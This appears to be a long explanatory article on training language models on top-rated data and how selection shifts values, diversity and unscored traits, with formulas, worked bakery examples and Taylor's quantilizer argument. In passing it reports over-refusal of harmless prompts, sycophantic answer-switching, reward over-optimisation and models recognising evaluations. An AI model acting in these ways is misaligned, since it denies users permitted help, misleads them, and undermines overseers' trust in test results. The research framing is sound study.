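# Training AI on Only the Best-Rated Human Behavior: What It Does to Values, Diversity and Bias

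## What it means to train on the best-rated slice of human behavior

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its developers rarely train it on everything people write. They collect texts or answers (the pool), give each one a number for how good it is (the score), and train on the highest-scoring ones. The score may come from a person who judges the items (a rater) or from software that predicts what raters would think.

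A model imitates its training data, so one trained only on good answers should give good answers. But a highly rated answer also has properties other than the quality that earned the rating, such as its length, its tone, its degree of risk-taking and perhaps a political slant. An unscored trait is a property like these that the score does not measure but that may accompany a high score. Most of the disagreement about training on top-rated material is about these traits.

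### How developers make a model, and where selection enters

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard three-stage recipe of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Developers select data at every stage.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web and a lot of it is junk, so developers use a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents to include. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open example. The team trained a small classifier to distinguish chat transcripts, instruction data and plain-language explanations from ordinary web pages, then scored every web document by how closely it resembled the first group. "Quality" here means something like "reads like a helpful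 explanation", which is a sensible goal for an assistant but a rather narrow idea of good writing. The team's example curve drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times each.

A pretrained model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it to reproduce chosen example responses. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject that this training usually scores the model only on the response, not the question, so the developers' choice of responses largely determines what it learns. Some developers pick demonstrations by hand, while others automate the selection. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using several judge models to score answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with cutoffs that vary by data source. According to Lambert, strong models now also write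 most of the example answers, so the "human behavior" in the pool is often a model's imitation of it.

Preference optimization starts with a rater comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Both approaches make the model less likely to produce the losing answers, whereas pure selection only leaves those answers out of the training data.

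In best-of-n sampling, developers sample n answers to a question from a model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This step doesn't change the model that produced the answers. When developers then fine-tune that model on the selected answers, Lambert calls the procedure rejection sampling, and gives 10 to 30 or more samples per question as typical.

Reward-weighted regression is gentler than cutting low-rated examples. It imitates every example, weighting each in proportion to some function of its reward. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) treats cutting and weighting as one operation, in which every item in the pool gets a weight and rejected items get a weight of zero.

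### One question, ten answers

Suppose someone writes, "I have $20,000 saved. Should I leave my office job to open a bakery?" Ten people answer, and a rater ranks the answers from 1 to 10 for overall quality.

| Score | Answer | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Four tidy paragraphs: sell at a weekend market for six months, then decide | Try part-time |
| 9 | A numbered plan to the same effect, with a list of permits | Try part-time |
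| 8 | A careful sum in which rent and ovens eat the savings by spring | Stay |
| 7 | "Yes, if you can pay six months' rent without selling a loaf" | Leave |
| 6 | A warm message of encouragement | Leave |
| 5 | A tip to ask a local baker for Saturday shifts | Try part-time |
| 4 | A vivid, badly spelled account by someone whose own bakery failed | Stay |
| 3 | "Do it. You only live once." | Leave |
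| 2 | "Bake at night, sleep at your desk." | Try part-time |
| 1 | "No." | Stay |

Suppose first that the answers are on ten web pages, and that a quality filter happens to rank them as the rater did and removes the bottom 40%. Three of the removed answers are one-liners, which are little loss. The fourth is the failed baker's, the only answer based on firsthand experience, and the filter may have removed it only because of its bad spelling.

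A developer curating demonstrations might keep only the top three of the ten answers. This is top-q selection, where q is the fraction kept, here 0.3. None of those three answers says to leave the job. The rater never scored caution, and the developer may never have thought about it.

Rejection sampling selects from answers generated by a model. If a model gives these ten answers equally often, and the best of every four it generates goes into the training data, the top answer is chosen in about 34% of the rounds and "Leave" is still chosen in 18%.

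Under reward weighting, with weights proportional to the scores, even "No." survives, at a fifty-fifth of the total weight.

The next table shows the advice a model would give if it reproduced each training mix exactly. The last column gives the average caution score, counting "leave" as 0, "try part-time" as 1 and "stay" as 2.

| Training data | Leave | Try part-time | Stay | Average caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
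| Whole pool | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Filter cuts bottom 40% | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Top three only | 0% | 67% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Best of four | 18% | 63% | 19% | 1.00 |
| Weighted by score | 29% | 47% | 24% | 0.95 |

With the same answers and ranking, caution falls under one method, rises under another and does not change under a third. The result depends on where the cautious answers rank and how heavily each method weights the top-ranked answers.

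When the pool covers many questions, a developer can keep either the best answer to each question or the best answers overall. In Lambert's example of five questions with four answers each, taking the top five overall selects two answers to one question and none to another. This can tilt the data toward easy questions. If answers to the bakery question usually get mediocre scores, the question might drop out of the data altogether.

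In practice, selecting examples by quality score also changes traits that the score doesn't measure. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on different tenths of a pool of roughly 300,000 examples, including a random tenth and the tenth with the highest quality scores. The model trained on the highest-scoring tenth did better on tasks than the one trained on the random tenth (71.6 against 67.9), but it also wrote longer answers and refused more harmless but sensitive requests (14.4% against 9.6%). The selected examples explain a good part of the increase in length and refusals, since they contained long answers at 1.68 times the pool's rate and refusal phrases at 1.47 times.

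### What counts as a value, and how researchers measure it

Whether a longer answer or an extra refusal counts as a change in values depends on how values are defined. Here, a model's values are the stances, priorities and risk attitudes it shows in its behavior across many situations, as measured by tests. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured a model's stances on contested questions. They asked it 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined the model's value on a topic as the share of its answers in each category. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92 of them.

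A test of refusals needs both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to test both, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process" as an example of the safe kind, an ordinary computing question with alarming words. In the original tests, one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 refused 6.4%. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used XSTest on a model trained on stock refusals, which refused 76% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

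Agreeing with false premises is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), in its survey of sycophancy tests, gives the example of a model that accepts a false assumption in a proof. Yang and colleagues used three measures. They pushed back on correct answers and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one; they had users state an opinion before asking for the model's; and they checked whether replies to people seeking advice flattered the asker or left a shaky premise unchallenged. SmolLM3, a small open model, switched to a wrong answer in 43% of cases on the pushback test and echoed the user in 92% on the opinion test. Anyone who quotes a single sycophancy figure for a model should probably say which test produced it.

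To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models pairs of investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They used many such choices to estimate how much return each model would give up for safety. All twelve models were risk averse. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favored it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) concludes with more confidence that at least some models have stable risk attitudes, across tasks as different as steering a drone and allocating investments.

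All of these tests measure expressed values, meaning what a model writes or picks under particular conditions. They don't show what the model "really" wants. A model's ability to name the value at stake in a story doesn't show this either, because, as *STONIC* (2026) points out, recognizing a value is different from preferring it.

The values a model shows depend a great deal on the task it is doing and the replies it is allowed to give. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million paired choices from five models, setting the same choice inside different jobs, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across jobs, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives elsewhere, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan,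 Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rank 16 values in the abstract with how they act in dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it always had to choose, and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

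Models also often recognize when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. Its behavior in ordinary use could differ from its behavior in tests.

So the sound way to study selection is to compare two models that differ only in what the developers selected, using the same test with the same wording. A gap between their scores is evidence that selection had an effect, even if neither score is very informative alone.

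### Three effects that people run together

People who criticize training on top-rated data tend to conflate three effects: the average shifts, variety shrinks, and the model picks up the raters' standards. The bakery answers can show each effect separately.

Suppose a thousand people answer, a hundred for each row of the first table. Each person adds a line about the cost of a food permit, and half the people in every row get it wrong. A developer checks the figures against the official fee list and drops the answers that got it wrong. The result is a shift by itself, and a welcome one, because average accuracy goes up while the advice stays split 30/40/30. No rater's taste affects which answers are kept.

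If we instead keep only those of the ten answers that give the most common advice, four remain, all saying to try part-time. This selection uses no ratings and leaves average caution unchanged at 1.00, but a model trained on these four answers would give everyone the same advice. An extreme loss of diversity, where a model gives nearly the same answer although many would be acceptable, is called mode collapse.

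The import of raters' standards is harder to isolate. Suppose two panels each keep the best answer on each side of the question. Management consultants might keep the answer with tidy paragraphs, the one with a careful sum and the one that gives a conditional yes. Retired bakers might prefer the answer about Saturday shifts, the one that offers encouragement and the one about the bakery that failed. Average caution is 1.00 for both panels and all three kinds of advice survive, so a test of stances would find no difference. The two models would still have learned from very different people, with different prose and different experience behind it. Each effect of selection applies to a particular trait, so a researcher who measures only advice will miss this one.

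The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding more raters from the same background will not correct for the tastes a model picks up from them, and a more varied panel will not restore variety if developers still keep only the one top-rated example.

### The views, and where they part

The most optimistic view is that the best-rated human behavior is safe to imitate. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, and argued that it gains much of the benefit of optimizing while limiting the harm. Chunting Zhou and colleagues make a different optimistic claim. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, their 2023 paper, argues that a small set of excellent examples is enough to make a good assistant.

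Suchin Gururangan and colleagues argued in 2022 that quality filters reflect their makers' ideas about whose writing counts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and extends the concern to raters, whose social position shapes their judgments and therefore what a model learns to value. The pseudonymous writer janus, who described mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in 2022, represents the view that tuning narrows what a model will say. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that selecting hard for a reward model's score can keep raising the score after the answers have started to get worse, which suggests that some answers at the very top of a ranking are there through luck or tricks.

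Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether scores still track quality among the highest-rated examples. If they do, Taylor's bargain looks good and stricter selection is better. If not, stricter selection makes a model worse past some point, and someone has to find that point. How strongly unscored traits correlate with the score is a separate question, and the answer may well differ from pool to pool.

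Researchers disagree most sharply about how deeply this training changes a model. Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's stances and that later preference optimization rarely moves them. Trhlik and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that post-training changes style and format but leaves the underlying values largely intact. In the bakery case, a model trained on the top three answers might give more cautious advice about surgery or emigration, or it might only have learned to write four tidy paragraphs.

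## How selection changes what a model imitates

The filter, the top-three cut, the best-of-four rule and the weighted mix all multiply each bakery answer's share of the pool by a number that depends on the answer's score. They differ only in how steeply that number rises with the score, and most of their effects follow from this steepness.

### One operation, different weights

Write p(x) for the share of the pool that answer x makes up, and w(x) for its weight. The training mix is

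p′(x) = w(x) · p(x),

where the weights average 1 over the pool. An answer with weight 2 becomes twice as common. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place most methods of tuning a model toward a reward in this family. Their one condition is that the weight never falls as the score rises.

Top-q selection has the simplest weights. It keeps the top-rated fraction q of the answers, which then make up all of the training data, so each gets weight 1/q. With a top-10% cut, every kept answer becomes ten times as common, and the best answer counts no more than one that barely qualified.

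In reward-weighted regression, the weight is the reward divided by the pool's average reward. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1997 that repeated weighted imitation of this kind never lowers the expected reward, and Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal gave the method its modern form in 2007. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derived the update exactly. Training maximizes the average of r(x) · log π(x), where r is the reward and π is the new model, and the best fit to a weighted data set is a model that reproduces the weighted shares. Hence

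π_new(x) = π_old(x) · r(x) / average r.

The mean reward rises by the variance of the reward divided by the old mean. The scores for the bakery answers have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 8.25, so the mean rises by 1.5, to 7.

Under this rule, adding the same number to every score changes the result, even though the ranking and the gaps between scores stay the same. If every bakery score rises by 100, the rule raises the average by only 0.08, because the weights are now nearly equal. Top-q selection and best-of-n avoid this problem because they use only the ranking. The rule also requires positive rewards, and Štrupl and colleagues show that some of the nonlinear rescalings people have used to make rewards positive can change which behavior counts as best.

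Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, used exponential weights instead. They looked for the largest expected improvement within a fixed KL divergence from the data, and the solution has weights proportional to

exp((r − v) / β),

where v is the usual reward in that situation and β sets how steep the weighting is. Subtracting v means that each answer competes with other answers to the same question, so the bakery question doesn't lose out just because its answers usually score poorly. Exponential weights can get very large, and Peng and colleagues had to clip them to keep training stable.

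For best-of-n, let u be the fraction of the pool that scores below a given answer. The answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be the winner, so the weight is

w = n · uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 10, the best answer gets a weight of 10, an answer at the 90th percentile gets 3.9, and a median answer gets 0.02.

Best-of-10 and a top-10% cut amplify the best answer equally, but the cut removes everything below the top tenth, while best-of-10 makes answers gradually less likely the lower they rank. About 35% of best-of-10 winners come from outside the top tenth of the pool, because all ten samples fall outside it that often.

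Most of these rules limit the factor by which any answer can become more common. The limit is 1/q for a cut, n for best-of-n, and the highest reward divided by the average reward for reward-weighted regression. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers rests on the 1/q limit. An excellent answer that makes up one in a million of the pool will still be very rare after one round of any of these three.

### How far the training mix moves from the pool

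KL divergence, the average of ln w over the training mix, is a natural measure of how far that mix is from the pool. If selection keeps the top fraction q of answers, each one kept has weight w = 1/q, so the divergence is ln(1/q). Keeping the top 10% therefore gives ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

For best-of-n, ln w = ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Among the winners, ln u averages −1/n, so the distance is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

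For n = 10 that is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. Weighting the bakery answers by score moves only 0.15.

The best-of-n figure is an upper bound, although researchers quoted it as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues explained why in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). The derivation assumes a pool so varied that the n samples are all different. If a model often repeats itself, some samples are duplicates that add no new options, so the true figure is lower.

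Their example is a model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-10 returns the good output unless all ten samples are bad, which happens once in 1,024 tries on average. Selection can at most double the good output's share, so the true distance never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is much smaller with ten equally common bakery answers, where the formula gives 1.40 nats for best-of-10 and the true distance is 1.36.

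Beirami and colleagues also proved that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap for best-of-10 is below 0.0002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for essays but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

### What happens to a trait nobody scored

Let t(x) be some unscored trait of answer x, such as caution. Its average in the training mix is the pool average of w · t. Since the weights average 1, subtracting the trait's pool average leaves

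change in average trait = average(w · t) − average(w) · average(t) = Cov(w, t).

The shift in the trait's average is exactly the covariance, over the pool, between the weight and the trait. Biologists know this identity as the selection term of the Price equation. It holds regardless of why the weight and the trait are related, so the average moves just the same whether raters dislike recklessness or careful people write better prose.

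The change in a trait's average depends on the trait's covariance with the weight each answer receives, which can differ in sign from its covariance with the score. Across the ten bakery answers, score and caution have a correlation of about −0.13. Weighting the answers by score lowered average caution, but keeping only the top three raised it, because a cut gives all seven removed answers zero weight, however their scores differ. A correlation over the whole pool can therefore mislead about the effect of a strict cut, so it is worth checking the top-ranked answers before relying on it.

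The identity is simpler for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. The trait's new rate is its old rate times the average weight of the answers that have it. The 1.68 for long answers in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues is such an average weight.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved a closely related result about imperfect scores. If a developer selects on a proxy, the gain equals the gain from selecting on the real objective, multiplied by how much more sharply the proxy separates the options and by how well it correlates with the objective. Up to a point, a crude proxy that separates options sharply can therefore produce a larger gain than a faithful score that barely distinguishes them.

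KL divergence is much less informative about traits. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard limit on how far the average reward can rise, which is the reward's maximum value times the square root of half the KL divergence. The underlying inequality applies to any bounded trait. If a trait runs from 0 to 1, its average can shift by at most 0.84 under best-of-10. For a top-10% cut the limit is 1.07, which rules nothing out because the average can't shift by more than 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that a similar square-root limit holds for unbounded rewards if extreme values are rare enough.

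### A worked example

Suppose that across a large pool, the score and the trait follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and correlate at 0.3. At this fairly weak correlation, the score accounts for 9% of the variance in the trait.

A top-10% cut keeps every answer that scores above 1.28. The average score of the kept answers is the height of the bell curve at 1.28 divided by the fraction kept, or 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.75. An answer's expected trait is 0.3 times its score, so the trait's average rises by 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.53 standard deviations.

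The score's variance among the survivors is 1 + 1.28 × 1.75 − 1.75², or about 0.17. Selection shrinks only the 9% of the trait's variance that is associated with the score, so the trait's variance becomes 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.17, or about 0.93.

The next table gives the same quantities for best-of-10, and for exponential weighting tuned to move exactly as many nats as the cut.

| Method | KL (nats) | Mean score | Score variance | Mean trait | Trait variance |
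|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Exponential weights | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The trait's average rises by about half a standard deviation, and the trait keeps nearly all of its spread. A researcher who tested the resulting model only for variety in this trait would find almost nothing wrong, and one who looked only at the average might call the shift moderate. The change is larger at the extreme. About 2.3% of the original pool lies more than two standard deviations above the pool's average, but after the cut about 6.3% of what remains is above that level. If the trait is willingness to take risks, very risky answers become almost three times as common, even though nobody rated the answers for risk.

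Exponential weighting shifts the whole bell curve upward without narrowing it, but a real pool has very few answers in the higher range, which limits the benefit.

The example depends heavily on its assumption of bell curves. In real data, the link between score and trait may disappear or reverse near the top, as it does among the bakery answers. Real data may also contain dozens of unscored traits, each with its own correlation with the score, and selecting by score shifts all of them.

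### Imitating only the successes

Often the score is pass or fail. A developer samples many attempts at a math problem, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. Russo calls this success conditioning and notes that it goes by several names, including rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability Q, and the average success rate is V. By Bayes' rule, the action's share among the successes is its share before selection times Q/V. This is the reward-weighted update again, with the chance of success as the reward.

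Russo proved that success conditioning exactly solves an optimization problem that nobody had set it. It finds the largest improvement (to a first approximation, when a task has many steps) available within a certain distance of the original behavior, and the data determine that distance. The distance here is the chi-squared divergence, which is simply the variance of the weights. At every step of a task, three quantities are equal:

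- the relative improvement from acting on the new shares at that step
- the chi-squared divergence between the new behavior and the old
- the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of their mean

So the method changes behavior only as much as it improves the success rate. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original behavior picks each half the time. After one round, the model picks them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the overall success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option. When success conditioning fails, it is usually because it hardly changes the original behavior, as in this example.

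The chi-squared measure also counts dropping a common action as a small change, but putting much probability on a rare one as a very large change. This fits the limits on amplification described above. Success conditioning can multiply an action's share by at most 1/V, so if half of all attempts succeed, no action's share can more than double.

Russo's guarantee that performance will not get worse has two conditions. First, the pass mark has to be the real objective. A high cutoff on a noisy score may not be, since it can favor risky choices that happened to succeed. Second, the model has to fit the selected data well. For text, Russo bounds the error in the success rate by the square root of half the excess training loss, summed over the whole answer. An excess of 0.02 nats, which is tiny for an answer hundreds of tokens long, allows an error of ten percentage points. This is a worst-case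 bound, so the actual error may well be smaller.

### One round and many

Repeated selection can narrow a model's answers much more than a single round does. Suppose a developer weights the bakery answers by score, trains a model on them, samples from it, and weights the samples by the same scores. After k rounds, each answer's share is proportional to its score raised to the power k. The top answer's share rises from 10% in the pool to 18% after one round, 45% after five and 88% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

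Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeated reward-weighted regression converges to the best possible behavior if the model can represent any behavior exactly. Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning does the same. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) found that it does, but only to the best behavior among actions in the original pool. An action that starts with zero probability stays there, so repetition can make a rare good answer universal but can't add a better one that the pool lacks.

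Repeated selection can also be slow. For one-step problems, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to come within a small gap ε of the best average reward grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the multiplier on that logarithm becomes arbitrarily large as the second-best option approaches the best. However close the two are, ln(1/D)/ε rounds are enough, where D is the best option's share of the original pool. In Russo's two-option example, the better option gains about 2% on the other each round and takes 230 rounds to reach a 99% share.

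Best-of-n compounds much faster. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (*BOND*, 2025) note that taking the best of N samples from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² from the original, so M rounds amount to best-of-Nᴹ. Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore equal one round of best-of-1,000, which moves the distribution up to 5.9 nats from the original, compared with 1.4 for a single round of best-of-10. In the bell-curve example, the unscored trait would shift by 0.97 standard deviations rather than 0.46.

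Repeated selection leads to different results in the bell-curve and bakery examples. With a correlation of 0.3, the trait's variance can never fall below 0.91 however hard a developer selects, because the pool always has many answers at every score, and the trait varies among them. The bakery pool has one answer at the top, and once it has taken over, every trait is fixed, including those that had nothing to do with the score. Real pools lie somewhere in between. They should behave more like the bell curves when a question has thousands of equally good answers, and more like the bakery when it has a single clear favorite.

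Convergence is also less certain when actions have partly random outcomes. Related methods train an agent to imitate the actions that led to a stated goal. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying these methods repeatedly gives near-optimal behavior when the environment is close to deterministic, but can be unstable otherwise. Writing text is deterministic in this sense, since each token a model picks is simply added to the text. When a model books a flight or trades shares, the result depends partly on chance, so a successful record includes luck that imitation can't reproduce.

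### Cutting against weighting

A strict cut also throws away data. A top-10% cut of 10,000 examples leaves 1,000, and whatever a model learns from them is noisier. For weighted data, statisticians use an effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. By this measure, weighting the bakery answers by score keeps 79% of the pool.

Weighting can also leave a smaller effective sample than cutting. In the bell-curve example, a few extreme answers carry most of the exponential weight, so the effective sample is only 1% of the pool, compared with 10% after the cut. Clipping addresses this kind of problem.

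Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on simulated walking robots. They trained agents on recorded runs, either keeping only the top 10% by total reward or keeping all the runs and giving the better ones more weight. They argue that both approaches correct the bias toward mediocre behavior, but that the cut greatly increases variance. (Variance here means instability in the trained agent's results, not the spread of a trait in the data.)

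Their results support this, though not uniformly. Both versions in the main comparison also included a term that kept the agent close to the recorded behavior. On the two-legged walker dataset made up mostly of poor runs, weighting scored 72.8 and cutting scored 53.9, with spreads of 7.5 and 11.0 across ten training runs. Across six datasets for the walker and a one-legged hopper, weighting had the smaller spread on five and the higher average on four. Cutting had the higher average on two of the three hopper datasets.

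The advantage of weighting probably depends on how much good data is left after a cut. A language-model developer who keeps the top tenth of 300,000 examples still has 30,000, so discarding the rest may hardly matter, but it matters a lot when there are only a few hundred recorded runs to begin with.

### Best-of-n and the least change for a given win rate

Gui and colleagues make the strongest claim for best-of-n, that at every n its win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL divergence. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the new distribution beats one from the pool. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), or 91% for best-of-10. To find the highest possible win rate, they derive the optimal weights, which are exponential in the answer's rank.

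Keeping only the top-rated answers does slightly worse than best-of-n sampling at the same KL divergence from the original pool. An answer from the top 10% beats a random answer from the pool 95% of the time, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. Best-of-26, which picks the best of 26 random answers, wins 96% of the time at about the same divergence.

Best-of-n takes a lot of computation because the model must generate n samples for every reply. Researchers have therefore tried to train a single model to reproduce its output distribution, which is called distillation. The obvious method is to fine-tune on the winning samples. In theory this gives exactly the right distribution, but Gui and colleagues got only marginal improvement from it. They did much better with BoNBoN, their method that combines fine-tuning on the winners with a comparison between the best and worst of eight samples. The comparison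 isn't enough on its own, because a model can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, and in practice the probability tends to shift to very long answers.

In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in answer length. Standard preference optimization nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates, although longer answers were not a goal. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the wins, so the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

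The proof that best-of-n makes the "least off-target change" concerns KL divergence, and Gui and colleagues found large differences in length that their KL estimates did not reflect. How much any particular trait shifts depends on its covariance with the weights, which best-of-n does not specifically keep small. A developer worried about length could instead pick the best answers within each length band and keep the bands in their original proportions. This would prevent any shift in length but lower the win rate somewhat. Best-of-n is a good default for a developer who doesn't know which traits to protect.

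BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, distills best-of-n into a model using a mix of the two directions of KL divergence. One direction heavily penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-n would give, so the model spreads its probability over too many answers. The other penalizes it for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid, which can make it collapse onto a few safe ones. BOND's practical version repeatedly distills best-of-2 from a slowly updated copy of the model, so ten full rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 without sampling a thousand answers. This makes it easy to select much more strongly than "best-of-2" suggests. In their summarization tests, the reward kept rising under the repeated version, while single-round versions with N of 4, 8 or 16 leveled off.

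A developer can also soften best-of-n. In the version that Aminian and colleagues study, a model generates n answers and one is chosen at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. An adjustable setting ranges from ordinary best-of-n to a plain sample from the pool. Values in between help most when the reward model is poor.

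## The view that selection safely improves on people

Keeping only the top fraction q of answers makes no answer more than 1/q times as common as it was in the pool. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, based a safety argument on this limit. Her argument is probably the best case yet for imitating the top slice of human behavior instead of building a machine to maximize its score.

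Maximizing a score is risky because scores rarely cover everything people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a program that is meant to make money on the stock market and whose score leaves out market crashes. If crashing the market earns a dollar more than any other plan, a program that maximizes its score will crash the market. Human traders sometimes do terrible things too, but most of their actions are ordinary, so a program that picks from those actions will mostly pick ordinary ones.

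A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted pool, such as the trades people make, weighting each action by how often people take it. When q is 1, it simply imitates the pool. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions in the pool.

### Why hidden harm grows by at most 1/q

Write D(a) for action a's share of the pool and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Since the cut multiplies no action's share by more than 1/q,

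Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score misses. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average harm under Q ≤ (average harm in the pool) / q.

The proof uses no information about what the harm is or which actions cause it, so designers only need to know that the people in the pool do little harm on average. They don't have to list everything that could go wrong.

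Suppose one human act in a thousand does harm of size 1 and the rest do none, so the average harm is 0.001. If q is 0.01, the worst case is that all the harmful acts score in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the kept acts and raise the expected harm to 0.1. If the harmful acts are spread evenly through the ranking, the expected harm stays at 0.001. The limit of 0.1 doesn't apply to a maximizer, because it picks a harmful act every time if that act has the highest score.

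*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one without inspecting any.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on harm. A method that picks some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q could break the limit, because nobody knows where the harm lies and all of it might lie in a. Every action's probability must therefore be at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

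A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since keeping a model close to a safe one is already common. Preference training often penalizes KL divergence for that purpose. But KL divergence is an average over all actions, so it can stay moderate while one rare action becomes vastly more likely. A top-10% cut has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000. Other changes to the model with the same divergence could raise it to about one in five.

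### How strict the cut should be

Demski and Garrabrant object that designers have no obvious way to estimate the pool's average harm or to choose an acceptable risk. They also say that adjusting q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

For example, suppose the pool's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and hidden harm averages 0.001 in the same units. If the cut keeps the top fraction q, the average score becomes 1 − q/2 and the worst-case average harm becomes 0.001/q.

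| q | Average score | Worst-case harm | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The guaranteed total peaks at a q of about 0.045 and then falls to zero, but the average score keeps rising down the table. A developer who sees only the score has no reason to stop tightening the cut.

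Two results are also somewhat reassuring. Most of the gain over imitation comes from the first, mild cut, and the best q is the square root of twice the average harm, so a tenfold error in estimating the harm changes it by a factor of only about three.

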